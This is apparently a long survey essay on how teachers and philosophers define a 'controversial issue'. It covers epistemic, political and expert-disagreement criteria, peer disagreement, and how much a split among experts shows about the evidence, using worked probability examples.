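
Defenders of the last, more sophisticated objection argue that every action should serve a basic human good, something worth pursuing for its own sake, such as life, knowledge or harmony between people. They say sex does this only within marriage between a man and a woman, because only then does it unite the couple as a single reproductive organism. Hand replied that many other sexual acts bring people emotionally closer, which is a kind of harmony. He also thought that pleasure should count as a basic good, because otherwise it would be wrong to do things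 just for enjoyment, such as chewing gum.

Hand concluded that nobody can rationally defend the view that homosexual acts are wrong, that the question is therefore not controversial, and that teachers should promote the view that such acts are morally legitimate.

The failure of three arguments is not enough to establish this conclusion, since there might be a fourth. *Reading Task* suggests that students who want to resist the conclusion look for a defensible argument in a paper by the legal philosopher John Finnis. Even so, opponents of homosexuality have had centuries and strong motives to make their case, and if these are the best arguments they have found, it is reasonable to doubt that a much better one exists. A new argument could reopen the question, just as new evidence can reopen a scientific one.

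Munday accepts Hand's conclusion but dislikes his approach. As a teacher he often witnessed homophobic abuse, and he thinks pupils and teachers need to confront one another about it. He fears that a teacher who follows Hand will declare the matter closed and stop the discussion. But directive teaching does not require this. A directive teacher may persuade only by rational means, so she has to let pupils raise objections and then answer them. Munday himself says that teachers might use Hand's arguments against homophobic remarks.

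### How much reason can decide

Trevor Cooling, another writer on religious education, objected to Hand's treatment of scripture. In *What is a controversial issue?*, he argued that Hand relied too heavily on the decisiveness of reason and gave too little attention to fairness, and he proposed a "diversity criterion" as an alternative. Hand responded in *Religion, reason and non-directive teaching* (2014). Cooling replied the same year that Hand had misunderstood him, because he wanted to temper the epistemic criterion with ethical concerns, not replace it.

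The charge about reason has some force. Hand grants that reasonable people can believe many religious claims. If it is reasonable to believe that God exists and speaks through the Bible, it might seem reasonable to accept what the Bible says about sex. Hand's reply about slavery blocks this step for people who think that some biblical commands are mistaken. A believer could reply that some commands applied only to ancient Israel and others apply to everyone. She would then have to explain why the command about sex applies to everyone, and readers could assess her explanation like any other argument.

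Cooling's point about fairness seems to concern how teachers should treat pupils, which doesn't make a question open. A teacher may owe a religious pupil courtesy and an accurate description of his beliefs, but she can give him both while thinking that the evidence and arguments are against him.

David Archard, a philosopher whom Bertucio quotes, argues more generally that people have to use reason to judge whether reasons are good, and that sincere, conscientious people may never agree on those judgments either. Hand replied that conscientious reasoners have agreed on important questions in most areas of life, including which moral reasons are good ones. Bertucio finds this hard to believe, given the state of public debate about abortion, euthanasia and torture.

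Hand's claim is more plausible than Bertucio allows. Abortion gets attention partly because people disagree about it, while no one holds a public debate about whether to torture children for fun. But abortion is the sort of question for which teachers need a criterion, and pointing to agreement on other questions doesn't help them with it.

Dearden had already admitted that serious and mature people can disagree about whether a question is controversial, with one side thinking the answer is known and the other thinking it is unresolved. He wondered whether a vote or a panel of experts could decide such cases, but he didn't propose a solution. He consoled himself that people usually agree about which questions are controversial.

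Such disagreements don't mean that there is no correct classification. Mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether a proof is valid, and one side is wrong. But a teacher can't wait for everyone to agree, so she will sometimes misclassify a question.

In *Revisited*, which first appeared online in November 2025, Hand surveys objections and concentrates on one, which he calls the "value worry" about the epistemic criterion. He argues that this objection fails. Anyone who applies the criterion to moral questions, as Hand did in 2007, needs some account of how argument can settle them, since no observation or experiment can show by itself that an act is wrong.

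### Whether one body of evidence can support two answers

Dearden assumed that contrary views can both be reasonable. The epistemologists Richard Feldman and Roger White deny this. They defend the *uniqueness thesis*, which says that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude (belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement) towards a claim. If they are right, two people with the same evidence can never reasonably give contrary answers to a question, so it seems that no question could satisfy Dearden's definition.

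Feldman imagines a detective who has strong evidence that one suspect committed a crime and equally strong evidence that another did, and knows that only one is guilty. It would be silly for her to choose a suspect and believe that he did it. She should suspend judgement until she learns more.

White argues that if the evidence allowed a juror to believe either answer, she might as well take a pill that gave her one of the two beliefs at random, since the evidence would permit whichever one she got. But no juror should reach a verdict that way, so White concludes that evidence does not permit both beliefs.

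Philosophers who reject uniqueness are called *permissivists*. One of them, Thomas Kelly, draws on William James's remark that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate goals. Someone who is very anxious to avoid errors will want more evidence before believing anything. Two palaeontologists could therefore look at the same evidence about the dinosaurs' extinction, and one could reasonably believe that an asteroid caused it while the other reasonably suspended judgement. If so, uniqueness is false, but this doesn't save Dearden's definition, because someone who suspends judgement has not given a contrary answer. Dearden needs cases in which two people can reasonably believe incompatible claims.

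Miriam Schoenfield's version of permissivism allows contrary answers to be reasonable. She argues that people may reasonably use different standards for judging evidence. Two physicists might agree about the result of every quantum experiment, but one might care most about having simple equations and the other about not postulating unobservable worlds. They could then reasonably accept incompatible interpretations of quantum mechanics. Schoenfield replies to White that each physicist thinks her own standards are a good guide to the truth, so neither would regard taking a pill that gave her a belief at random as an equally good way of forming one.

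White's defenders can fairly ask why a physicist who grants that other standards are just as reasonable should keep trusting her own. Permissivists have not given an answer that everyone accepts.

People who accept uniqueness can still distinguish open from settled questions. They can call a question open when suspending judgement is the only reasonable attitude. Tillson takes a similar view in his 2023 article, arguing that if contrary hypotheses explain all the data equally simply and equally well, people should withhold assent from both. He finds White and Feldman convincing and notes that Hand is committed to permissivism. On this approach, Dearden's definition needs a small change, so that it refers to answers the evidence has not ruled out instead of views that people may reasonably hold.

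The change creates a difficulty if confidence comes in degrees. Suppose the evidence justifies being exactly 70% confident that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. Only one attitude is reasonable, but the question still seems open. At 99.99% it would seem settled. No figure in between marks the point where the evidence has ruled out the alternatives, so the epistemic criterion has a vague boundary, as Bailey's did. The justified level of confidence at least depends on the evidence rather than on how many people hold each view.

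Uniqueness also conflicts with Tillson's earlier objection to the Exclusive Argument, that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable. If uniqueness is true, evidence never does this. A teacher who persuades students of an answer when they ought to suspend judgement has gone beyond what the evidence supports, much as Hand said. But Hand can use this defence only if he stops saying that reasonable people hold contrary beliefs about religion.

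A teacher can treat the interpretation of quantum mechanics as open without deciding who is right about uniqueness, because either way she should not persuade her students of one interpretation. But the answer affects what she should say about physicists who have made up their minds. If Schoenfield is right, physicists who believe rival interpretations may all be reasonable. If Feldman and White are right, and the evidence doesn't favour any interpretation, all these physicists are more confident than they should be.

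## Value questions, political criteria and mixed definitions

Two people can agree on how many soldiers conscription would raise and how many of them would die, but still disagree about whether a state may force anyone to fight. Under Dearden's definition, this question is controversial if both answers are consistent with reason, so anyone who applies the definition needs to know how far argument can decide a question of value.

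The Humanities Project treated only value questions as controversial. Lawrence Stenhouse, who directed it, prepared material for British secondary schools on subjects such as war, poverty, the family and relations between the sexes. He and his colleagues defined a controversial issue as one that divides students, parents and teachers because it involves a value judgement, which prevents evidence and experiment from settling it. They asked teachers to chair discussions of these issues without taking sides.

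The word "because" matters in this definition, since almost every practical question involves some value judgement. Whether surgeons should wash their hands depends on whether infection is bad, and no experiment shows that it is. But the doctors who resisted handwashing in the 1850s agreed that infection was bad. They doubted that their hands carried it, so their dispute was about a fact, and the definition excludes it.

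The definition works less well for slavery. Americans in 1850 disagreed about slavery largely because of their values, and no experiment could have shown who was right. The definition therefore makes slavery controversial, even though slavery's defenders had no good explanation for why liberty mattered so much for themselves and so little for the people they owned. Stenhouse and his colleagues mention evidence and experiment but leave out argument, which can sometimes settle a question that no experiment could.

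### How far argument can settle a question of value

In his 2023 article, Tillson suggests extending his rule about matching confidence to the evidence to questions of whether an act is permissible. The arguments about torturing children for fun all support the conclusion that it is wrong, so a teacher should leave her class certain of that, but less certain about whether eating meat is wrong.

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives a reason to doubt that this will work. He imagines a catastrophe that destroys the natural sciences. Later generations revive scientific vocabulary from surviving fragments, but they lack the theories that gave the words their meaning, so they argue with no way to decide who is right. MacIntyre thinks modern moral debate is in this condition. In the abortion debate, for example, one side may begin with the fetus's right to life and the other with a woman's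 right to control her body. Each conclusion follows from its premises, but the two sides share no standard for weighing the premises against each other.

People who start from different moral premises often reach the same conclusion, as utilitarians, Kantians and most religious believers now do about slavery. Bertucio therefore goes too far in concluding that anyone who declares a moral question closed is only proclaiming her own preferences. One could call a moral question settled when every defensible set of premises leads to the same answer, and open otherwise. MacIntyre's worry remains, though, because people also disagree about which premises are defensible.

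The philosopher W. B. Gallie offered a more optimistic explanation of endless disputes in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He thought people could keep disagreeing about the proper use of certain concepts, with good arguments on every side, and that the disagreement might even be useful. He set out seven conditions for such a concept, and democracy was one of his examples.

- The concept expresses approval. To call a country democratic is usually to praise it.
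- What it praises is complex. Democracy includes the power to choose and remove governments, an equal chance to seek office, and active participation by citizens.
- People can rank these parts differently without absurdity.
- The achievement can change in ways nobody can predict, as circumstances do.
- Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and defends its own use against theirs.
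- All sides trace the concept to an example whose authority they accept, which for democracy is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality.
- Their competition plausibly helps to preserve or improve what they all admire.

Gallie added the last two conditions to distinguish an essentially contested concept from a confused one. Without a shared example, two groups might be using one word for two things, like the men arguing about James's squirrel.

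Two people might agree on all the facts about a country with fair elections and a turnout of 30%, yet disagree about whether it is democratic. Giving each meaning of "democratic" its own word wouldn't end their argument, because they would still disagree about what such a country ought to improve. But a question that uses an essentially contested concept may still have just one reasonable answer. North Korea, for example, is not democratic under any sensible ranking of the parts of democracy.

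### Public values

Some philosophers do not want teachers to have to decide which moral premises are defensible. Petrovic (2016) explains in *Introduction* that, under the political criterion, a moral question is controversial when the public values of a liberal democratic state do not entail an answer. Racial discrimination violates those values, so a teacher in a state school should teach that it is wrong. The same values imply no judgment for or against sex before marriage, so she should leave that question to her students.

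Hand objects that this confuses teaching with law. In a passage that Anders and Shudak quote, he says that directive moral education involves giving advice, whereas the distinction between public and private values exists to limit what the state may command. For example, a liberal state shouldn't force adults to eat vegetables, and its public values don't require anyone to like them, but few people think a teacher should stay neutral on whether it is better to eat vegetables or crisps.

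The objection shows that the political criterion is too broad, but Hand is too quick to call the distinction irrelevant. Children usually have to go to school, and taxpayers have to pay for it. If a government told every state school to advise children to become Catholics, Protestant parents would have a reasonable complaint even though nobody forced their children to convert.

Anders and Shudak also object that public values change. They say that people once condemned divorce because it seemed to threaten the stable families that a democratic state depended on. The question later became controversial, and most people now regard divorce as a choice for consenting adults. On Anders and Shudak's account, the political criterion implies that the question was settled first one way and then the other.

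This objection is weaker against Petrovic, who means principles such as equality and autonomy, whatever the public currently thinks they require. On his view, a society could have been wrong about what its own principles implied for divorce. But teachers would then have to work out the implications by argument, much as Hand wants, but starting from liberal principles. Bertucio replies that liberalism is only one contested set of assumptions. Correct reasoning from those assumptions will not reassure a Catholic parent who rejects them.

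### What is live in politics

In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy propose a "politically authentic" criterion, under which a political question is open for teaching when it has traction in public life. Signs of traction include ballot measures, court cases, party platforms, bills in a legislature and the demands of political movements.

Their reason is that schools should prepare students to take part in decisions that citizens are actually making. They argue that telling students there is one right answer does not prepare them for an upcoming state vote on banning same-sex marriage. They also worry that the epistemic criterion holds political positions to the standards of moral philosophy, which are higher than those of ordinary politics, and would exclude important issues from discussion.

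One objection to their test is that it lets in unreasonable positions. In the American South of the 1950s, racial segregation was on ballots and in courts, platforms and legislatures. A party that won enough votes by promising to deport a religious minority would make the deportation politically authentic. Hess and McAvoy partly accept this result because, as Bertucio notes, they want students to be ready for consequential debates even when some of the positions are irrational.

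Hess and McAvoy discuss a teacher who asked his class whether torture was an acceptable method of interrogation, and presented the question as open. He later realised that his choice of materials had steered the students towards saying no. Hess and McAvoy think he was wrong to steer them after calling the question open, but they recognise his dilemma. The question was live in American politics, because defenders of the Bush administration were arguing that torture could prevent attacks and save lives, but the teacher also had a duty to uphold respect for human dignity.

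Tillson replies that their argument supports discussing such questions, which directive teaching allows. This answers most of the argument about preparing voters. But a student who knows that the teacher is trying to change his mind may be less willing to say what he thinks, so a directive discussion is not quite the same as a neutral one. Directive teaching about torture seems justified even so.

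### What reasonable citizens can accept

Some defenders of neutrality start from the idea that reasonable people will always disagree about how to live. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls attributed this disagreement to several difficulties that he called the *burdens of judgement*. Assisted dying illustrates how they arise.

The evidence on how often patients feel pressure to die is complex and hard to assess. People who agree on which considerations are relevant may still give them different weights. Concepts such as "unbearable suffering" have borderline cases. Someone who nursed a dying parent may weigh the same facts differently from someone whose disabled sister has had to fight for treatment. There are different kinds of moral considerations on both sides, such as mercy and the protection of vulnerable people, and they are hard to compare. No law can realise every value,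 so a society has to give up something worth having whichever law it chooses.

These difficulties explain how careful people could disagree without being stupid or selfish, but they don't show that both sides of a particular dispute have been careful. Slaveholders, for example, could also have said that they had different experiences and weighed the considerations differently.

Rawls concluded that when citizens decide constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, they should rely on reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept. A reasonable citizen, in his sense, is roughly someone who regards others as free and equal and is willing to cooperate with them on fair terms. This is a political virtue and has little to do with judging evidence, so someone who is certain that vaccines cause autism may still be reasonable in this sense.

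Matthew Clayton and David Stevens extend the idea to schools. They say education policy should follow principles acceptable to all politically reasonable people, because citizens have to pay for state schools and live under the laws that govern them. Tillson admits this is attractive, because when people can endorse the aims they have to support, they are more like partners in a common enterprise than subjects of someone else's power.

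He argues, however, that the freedom Clayton and Stevens value gives them a reason to teach the truth even when some citizens reject it, because people cannot fully decide how to live if they are misinformed. Tillson mentions Arthur C. Clarke's story about Tibetan monks who compile a list of all the names of God, which they believe is the purpose of the universe. If the monks were mistaken, they might well want someone to tell them before they spent their lives on the list.

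Ignorance can also stop people from fulfilling their duties to one another, and nobody can predict which truths they will need. Beliefs about the climate, for example, came to matter for justice only in the past century or so. Clayton partly addresses this by letting governments take a stand on claims that bear on citizens' duties, such as a duty not to endanger children by leaving them unvaccinated.

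Tillson thinks this concession undermines the whole position. He imagines reasonable citizens disagreeing about whether a supplement, substance Z, makes medical treatment more effective. Officials want to know whether children taught to doubt that it does would neglect their duties. To find out, the officials must judge whether Z works, and either answer is a claim that some reasonable citizens reject. Clayton and Stevens must therefore either let schools stay neutral about dangerous falsehoods or abandon the rule that policy must be acceptable to all reasonable citizens.

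A follower of Rawls could answer that citizens may rely on the conclusions of science when those are not controversial. If a conclusion is controversial whenever citizens disagree about it, officials may not rely on the finding that vaccines are safe. If it is controversial only when the evidence leaves more than one reasonable answer, they may rely on that finding, but they are then using the epistemic criterion rather than asking what everyone accepts.

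Tillson's argument is strong for facts like these and weaker for ultimate values. He would let schools promote a theory of the good life if it were well enough supported, and a government that misjudged that support could do great harm. But he also says people should be humble where brilliant inquirers have long argued without agreeing, so he probably wouldn't want schools to promote most such theories.

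His comparison of Clayton and Hand shows why the choice of principle matters even when the policies coincide. Both want non-directive religious education. Hand thinks the evidence about God is indeterminate. Clayton thinks it counts against God's existence, but he also thinks schools shouldn't take sides among reasonable citizens. If Clayton adopted Hand's principle and kept his own view of the evidence, he would have to recommend teaching children that there is no God.

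### A definition with four conditions

None of these tests considers both who is disagreeing and how much the answer matters to the public. Emily Robertson combines the two in a definition that she takes from the American psychologist Edward Thorndike. In January 1937, The Harvard Crimson's *Thorndike Will Speak* announced that he would give a free public lecture on "The Teaching of Controversial Subjects" and discuss the rights and duties of teachers. U.S. Intellectual History Blog lists the four conditions that Robertson draws from the lecture:

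1. People disagree.
2. Those who disagree are fairly competent on the question.
3. The dispute persists, and people have an emotional investment in it.
4. Matters of public concern are at stake.

A question that meets all four conditions is maximally controversial. In her scheme, a dispute between experts and the public meets all but the second, and a dispute solely among experts meets only the first two. Gun control, evolution and the interpretation of quantum mechanics are plausible examples of the three kinds, respectively.

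The classification is useful because it explains why people can be equally angry about two questions that a teacher should treat differently. Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy*, a review of the book Robertson wrote with the historian Jonathan Zimmerman, describes the distinction between maximal and expert-against-public disputes as the book's main contribution. For evolution and global warming, Robertson and Zimmerman want teachers to encourage respect for experts' judgement and for how they reach it. For maximally controversial questions, they recommend non-directive teaching.

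But Robertson's three categories don't cover every combination of the four conditions. Economists disagree about how much capital banks should have to hold, and the answer could affect millions of people in a financial crisis, but hardly anyone outside finance gets emotional about it. This dispute meets the first, second and fourth conditions, so it fits none of the categories. It would be odd if it became a better topic for a lesson only after people got angry about it.

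In its own introduction, *The Case for Contention* (Zimmerman and Robertson) gives emotion less prominence and requires conflict among knowledgeable people on an issue that matters deeply to the public. *Teaching Controversial Issues in American Schools* (Robertson 2018) calls issues maximally controversial when fairly knowledgeable people reasonably disagree. Taken literally, this would include disputes among physicists that the public has never heard of. Competent people can disagree for bad reasons, so adding the word "reasonably" makes the definition partly epistemic, whereas otherwise it would only count the opinions of people who meet a standard of competence.

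The book's example of racial segregation shows why this matters. Zimmerman and Robertson say that state-sponsored segregation was hugely controversial in 1947, when California considered banning controversial subjects from its schools, but no longer is. Many educated people defended it then. If their education made them competent, a teacher at the time should have been neutral about it. If disagreement must also be reasonable to make a question controversial, she had a good case for teaching that segregation was wrong, since its defenders had no adequate reason for treating black citizens as they did.

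Zimmerman and Robertson handle climate change better by dividing it into separate questions. They would not let a class debate whether humans have changed the climate, but they would insist that it debate how to respond and who should pay. Many policy questions have this structure, including whether AI development should slow. People may need to settle some facts before arguing about how to balance the interests at stake, and the policy can remain open after the facts are settled.

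### Two questions under every criterion

In 2012, voters in five American states decided ballot measures on same-sex marriage, and Americans also disagreed about whether human activities were warming the climate. The table shows whether each question was controversial in the United States that year under each criterion.

| Criterion | Should the law let same-sex couples marry? | Are human activities warming the climate? |
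|---|---|---|
| Social, counting the public | Yes | Yes |
| Social, counting only experts | Depends on who the experts are | No |
| Humanities Project | Yes | No, because it is a question of fact |
| Epistemic | Depends on the arguments | No |
| Political | No, if public values require equal marriage | Does not apply |
| Politically authentic | Yes | Meant for political questions, but yes if applied anyway |
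| Robertson's four conditions | Maximally, if competent people disagreed | No, an expert-against-public dispute |

The verdicts on climate change differ mainly because some tests count everyone's views and others give weight to evidence or expertise. Same-sex marriage is harder because people can apply the same criterion and get different results. Anders and Shudak say it is controversial under the epistemic criterion, since people have reached contrary positions by rational thought, and they cite the reasoning in court decisions. Hand's arguments about homosexual acts suggest the opposite. If there is nothing wrong with the acts, opponents of same-sex marriage need some other reason for excluding the couples. Judges gave reasons on both sides, but a reader still has to decide whether those reasons were good.

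The political criterion's verdicts can also change over time. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution guarantees same-sex couples the right to marry, which gave supporters of the criterion a stronger case for calling the question settled. Much of the dispute then moved to whether florists and other businesses could refuse to serve gay couples on religious grounds. Zimmerman and Robertson thought schools should discuss this question, though they thought Americans might soon see such refusals as morally equivalent to racial discrimination.

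## What disagreement among experts shows about the evidence

Editors, teachers and officials often treat a question as open because experts disagree about it. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Experts disagree about the question.
2. If the evidence decided the question, experts would agree.
3. So the evidence does not decide the question, and the question is open.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a survey can often establish the first one. The second is much harder to defend.

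How much experts can disagree depends on what counts as an expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, says that an expert in the strong sense has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. If two people give opposite answers to most of a field's main questions, at least one of them is not an expert in this sense. But nobody could use this definition to identify the experts without already knowing the answers. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert need only know the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Experts in this weaker sense can disagree about almost anything, so what their disagreement shows about the evidence depends on why they disagree.

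### Ten causes of disagreement

In *Why do experts disagree?* (2022), Deroover, Knight and colleagues sorted the causes of expert disagreement into ten kinds, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with six specialists from fields such as nursing, nutrition and education. Two kinds concern the experts themselves, four their information, and four the uncertainty of research. The researchers made the list to help people cope with conflicting health advice, but it can also be used to test the second premise.

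| Cause | Example | Can it divide experts over a settled question? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | An expert mistakes a chance correlation for a real effect | Yes |
| Motivation | A funder's interests or an expert's worldview affects what she reports | Yes |
| Type of evidence | One expert relies on trials, another on observational studies | Yes, if one of them gives good evidence too little weight |
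| Availability of evidence | An expert has not seen a recent paper | Yes |
| Input ambiguity | One expert means wine, another means alcohol in general | Yes, because they are answering different questions |
| Outcome ambiguity | One expert measures bone density, another counts fractures | Yes, for the same reason |
| Expert pertinence | Several fields study a topic, and it is unclear whose expertise is relevant | Yes |
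| Human judgement | Equally competent experts set up a problem differently | Sometimes |
| Inherent uncertainty | Chance affects the outcome that experts are trying to predict | No, because nobody can know the outcome yet |
| Tentative knowledge | Researchers are still revising their theories and measurements | Rarely |

Experts make plain errors more often than their credentials suggest. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi uses psychological studies to argue that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. A settled question doesn't become open again because an expert gets it wrong.

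Differences over method are harder to classify. Someone who trusts only randomised trials may say that the effect of a food on heart disease is unproven, while a colleague who gives weight to decades of observational studies accepts it. Sometimes both positions are reasonable. But the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is decisive, even though nobody has randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years.

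Whether a question is settled can also depend on whose evidence counts. Tobacco companies did a lot of research that they never meant to publish, so their scientists knew things that outside experts did not. Under Dearden's definition, only public knowledge counts, so a company's scientists could know the answer to a question that was still open for everyone else.

Many disputes about health are partly about definitions. Deroover and colleagues give the example of studies on vitamin D and fractures, which differ in dose, in whether they add calcium, and in whether they include only women, only frail and elderly people, or people who are physically active. Two experts who disagree about whether "vitamin D prevents fractures" may both be right about the people and doses they have in mind. Experts may also agree that a lack of vitamin D makes fractures more likely but disagree about whether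 to recommend supplements, which depends partly on values.

Disagreement can also make experts' beliefs seem further apart than they are. Scientists often work on a theory because it looks promising, without being convinced that it is true. Scientists in two laboratories with rival research programmes may largely agree on which theory is more likely to be correct.

So the second premise is false as stated. The weaker claim that open questions divide experts more often than settled ones do is more plausible. Suppose that half the questions in a field are open, and that experts split on 80% of the open questions and 20% of the settled ones. Someone who learns that experts have split on a question should raise her probability that it is open from 50% to 80%. If a rich industry keeps experts divided on 60% of the settled questions rather than 20%, she should raise it only to about 57%.

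To make this adjustment, she needs to know roughly why experts in the field tend to disagree, and laypeople are not good at judging this. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, asked Americans to rate possible reasons for scientific disputes. The answers fell into three groups: research process and competence, interests and values, and complexity and uncertainty. People did not separate a difference in method from a lack of skill, although only a lack of skill is a reason to discount someone's opinion. The reasons they chose also seemed to depend more on their attitudes and worldviews than on what they knew about science.

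### When equals disagree

Suppose that nobody is biased or incompetent, and everyone has the same evidence. Does disagreement then show that a question is open?

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) gives the standard example. Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them, Ana and Ben, work out the shares in their heads. Ana gets $43 each, and Ben gets $45. They have done this for years, and when they have checked their disagreements with a calculator, each has been right about equally often. What should Ana think now?

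*Conciliationists*, including Christensen, say that she should become much less confident in $43 and treat $45 as about equally likely. She felt sure of her arithmetic, but so did Ben, and their records give her no reason to think the mistake is his. Adam Elga thinks people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. He points out that if Ana always favoured her own answer, she would gradually come to believe that she was better at arithmetic than Ben, without checking a single bill. According to Lougheed (2019), Feldman went further and concluded that people should suspend judgement on any question where they find that a peer disagrees with them.

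*Steadfast* views allow Ana to keep her belief in at least some cases. Kelly (2006) defends such a view, giving great weight to who responded correctly to the original evidence. If Ana added correctly, the figures on the bill support $43, and Ben's mistake doesn't change them. Conciliationists answer that Ana can't tell which of them made the mistake, so advice to stand firm if she is right doesn't help her. But people often can't tell whether they have reasoned well, and it would be odd if that meant good reasoning justified no more confidence than bad reasoning.

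Neither side thinks Ana must take every answer seriously. If Ben had said $450, about twice the whole bill, she could assume he had made a mistake or was joking. But conciliationists usually insist that she judge his reliability without relying on the calculation in dispute. Without a rule like this, a man who believed that vaccines cause autism could dismiss every epidemiologist on the grounds that they were wrong about vaccines.

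Philosophers have not settled the matter, which is especially awkward for conciliationists. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen said he was significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists accepted it, but suspected he was still a little more confident than conciliationism allows.

If conciliationists are right, an even split among peers should make every expert in the field less confident. Their disagreement is higher-order evidence, so a lasting split could make a question open even if the data, properly understood, supported one answer. Much of the original inference would then hold, but only for disputes among real peers, and few scientists have exactly the same evidence and judge it equally well. On a steadfast view, an expert who has understood the data correctly may keep her opinion, and the question may be as settled as before.

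For laypeople, the two views have nearly the same result. A waiter who hears Ana say $43 and Ben say $45, but has not seen the bill, has no calculation of his own to stand by and so no reason to prefer either answer. But he would be wrong to conclude that the bill does not settle the answer.

Readers of the American columnist Marilyn vos Savant were in a similar position in 1990. She had described a game show in which a contestant picks one of three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the others. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch. Vos Savant said switching wins the car two times in three. She was right, because the first choice is wrong two times in three, and whenever it is wrong, the car is behind the other closed door.

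Thousands of people wrote to tell vos Savant she was mistaken, including close to a thousand with doctorates. A reader who couldn't follow the proof, and knew only what the people with doctorates thought, would have had little reason to be confident in her answer. Vos Savant still knew her answer was correct, because she could check the proof. Anyone can list the possible cases in a few minutes, and after doing so she had good reason to think that her critics had not. She therefore had reason to stay confident when the first letters arrived, although a strict conciliationist might say that she should have wavered.

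### Choosing between experts

A layperson who can't assess the evidence may still be able to assess the people. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could justify trusting one expert more than another:

- *The experts' arguments.* A layperson usually can't check the technical claims, but she may notice that one expert rebuts every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered. Fluency is a poorer guide, because a coached witness can acquire it.
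- *Agreement from other experts.* She can find out how many others take each side.
- *Other experts' appraisals of the two.* These include degrees, professional accreditation and posts.
- *Interests and biases.* Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Among those sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.
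- *Track records.* Most people today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. A layperson can therefore check an expert's old predictions even if she couldn't have made them.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson has for deciding which expert to trust. They are least useful when an expert's important predictions cannot be checked yet, or when people cannot agree on what would count as success.

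Counting experts is easier, but he shows that it can go badly wrong. Suppose that an expert, X, believes a claim, H. This supports H to the extent that X is more likely to believe it if it is true than if it is false, which we can express as a ratio:

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If a second expert, Y, also believes H, we multiply by another ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

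Suppose Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes. Both probabilities in the second ratio are then 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. A thousand disciples would add nothing either, although each is exactly as reliable as X. The same is true if Y adopts only 80% of X's opinions, regardless of whether they are true, because the ratio is then 0.8/0.8, which is still 1.

Expert Y's agreement with expert X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Y might have run a separate experiment, or might have started from X's reasons and looked for flaws that X had missed. Because of this second possibility, experts who read each other's work can still add evidence.

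A minority can have more evidence on its side than a majority if the majority's opinions are not independent. Suppose that nine experts say yes and three say no, and that each is right with probability 0.6. If all twelve judged separately, the odds would favour the nine by about 11 to 1. If the nine were all repeating one person's opinion, they would count as one expert, and the odds would favour the three by 2.25 to 1.

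### Sixty against forty

The same arithmetic shows how little one can learn from a split alone. Suppose 100 experts independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 0.6 probability of being right. Before hearing from them, we consider both answers equally likely. Sixty say yes and forty say no.

Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. Forty of the yes answers cancel the forty noes, leaving twenty, so the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The 60–40 split would therefore justify near certainty here that the answer is yes, even though it scores 0.96 out of 1 on the contention scale that Dori-Hacohen and colleagues use.

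Real experts go to the same graduate schools, read the same journals and use the same data, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If n experts' opinions correlate with one another at r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 100/20.8, or about 4.8. A 60–40 split among 4.8 experts is a lead of roughly one, so the odds in favour of yes fall to about 1.5 to 1.

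| Correlation between opinions | Equivalent number of independent experts | Approximate odds for the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3,300 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 59 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.5 to 1 |

The odds in the last three rows are approximate, because the formula describes how much the average of equally correlated opinions varies, and the exact odds would depend on why the opinions are correlated. But the approximation is good enough to show that a small correlation can matter more than a large number of experts. With a correlation of 0.2, even ten thousand experts would provide no more information than five independent ones.

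If a hundred experts judged a question independently, each with a 90% chance of being right, we would expect about ninety of them to give the same answer. A 60–40 split would be so improbable that we should doubt the 90% figure, or the assumption of independence, before trusting the majority.

A 60–40 split among experts is compatible with evidence that makes one answer almost certain and with evidence that barely favours either. To tell which, we need to know how reliable the experts are and how independently they formed their opinions, and headlines about a divided field seldom include either fact.

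### Physicists on quantum mechanics

Physicists have good reason to treat the interpretation of quantum mechanics as an open question, but their disagreement is only a small part of that reason.

In 2025 the journal *Nature* sent a survey by e-mail to over 15,000 people who had recently published work on quantum mechanics. People at a centenary meeting on Heligoland could answer it too. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports the 1,101 responses. The Copenhagen interpretation, which treats measurement as forcing a quantum object into a definite state, was the favourite of 36%. Another 17% preferred approaches that treat the theory as describing only information, 15% chose the option that included many worlds, and 7% chose Bohm's theory, in which a wave guides particles that have definite positions.

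Only about 7% of the people *Nature* approached replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. *Nature* later acknowledged that the survey had also wrongly grouped many worlds with another interpretation, consistent histories. Still, MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists' Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) also describes wide disagreement among 33 participants polled at a 2011 conference in Austria. According to CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025), the *Nature* results show a range of views in every generation, so the dispute is not simply between older and younger physicists.

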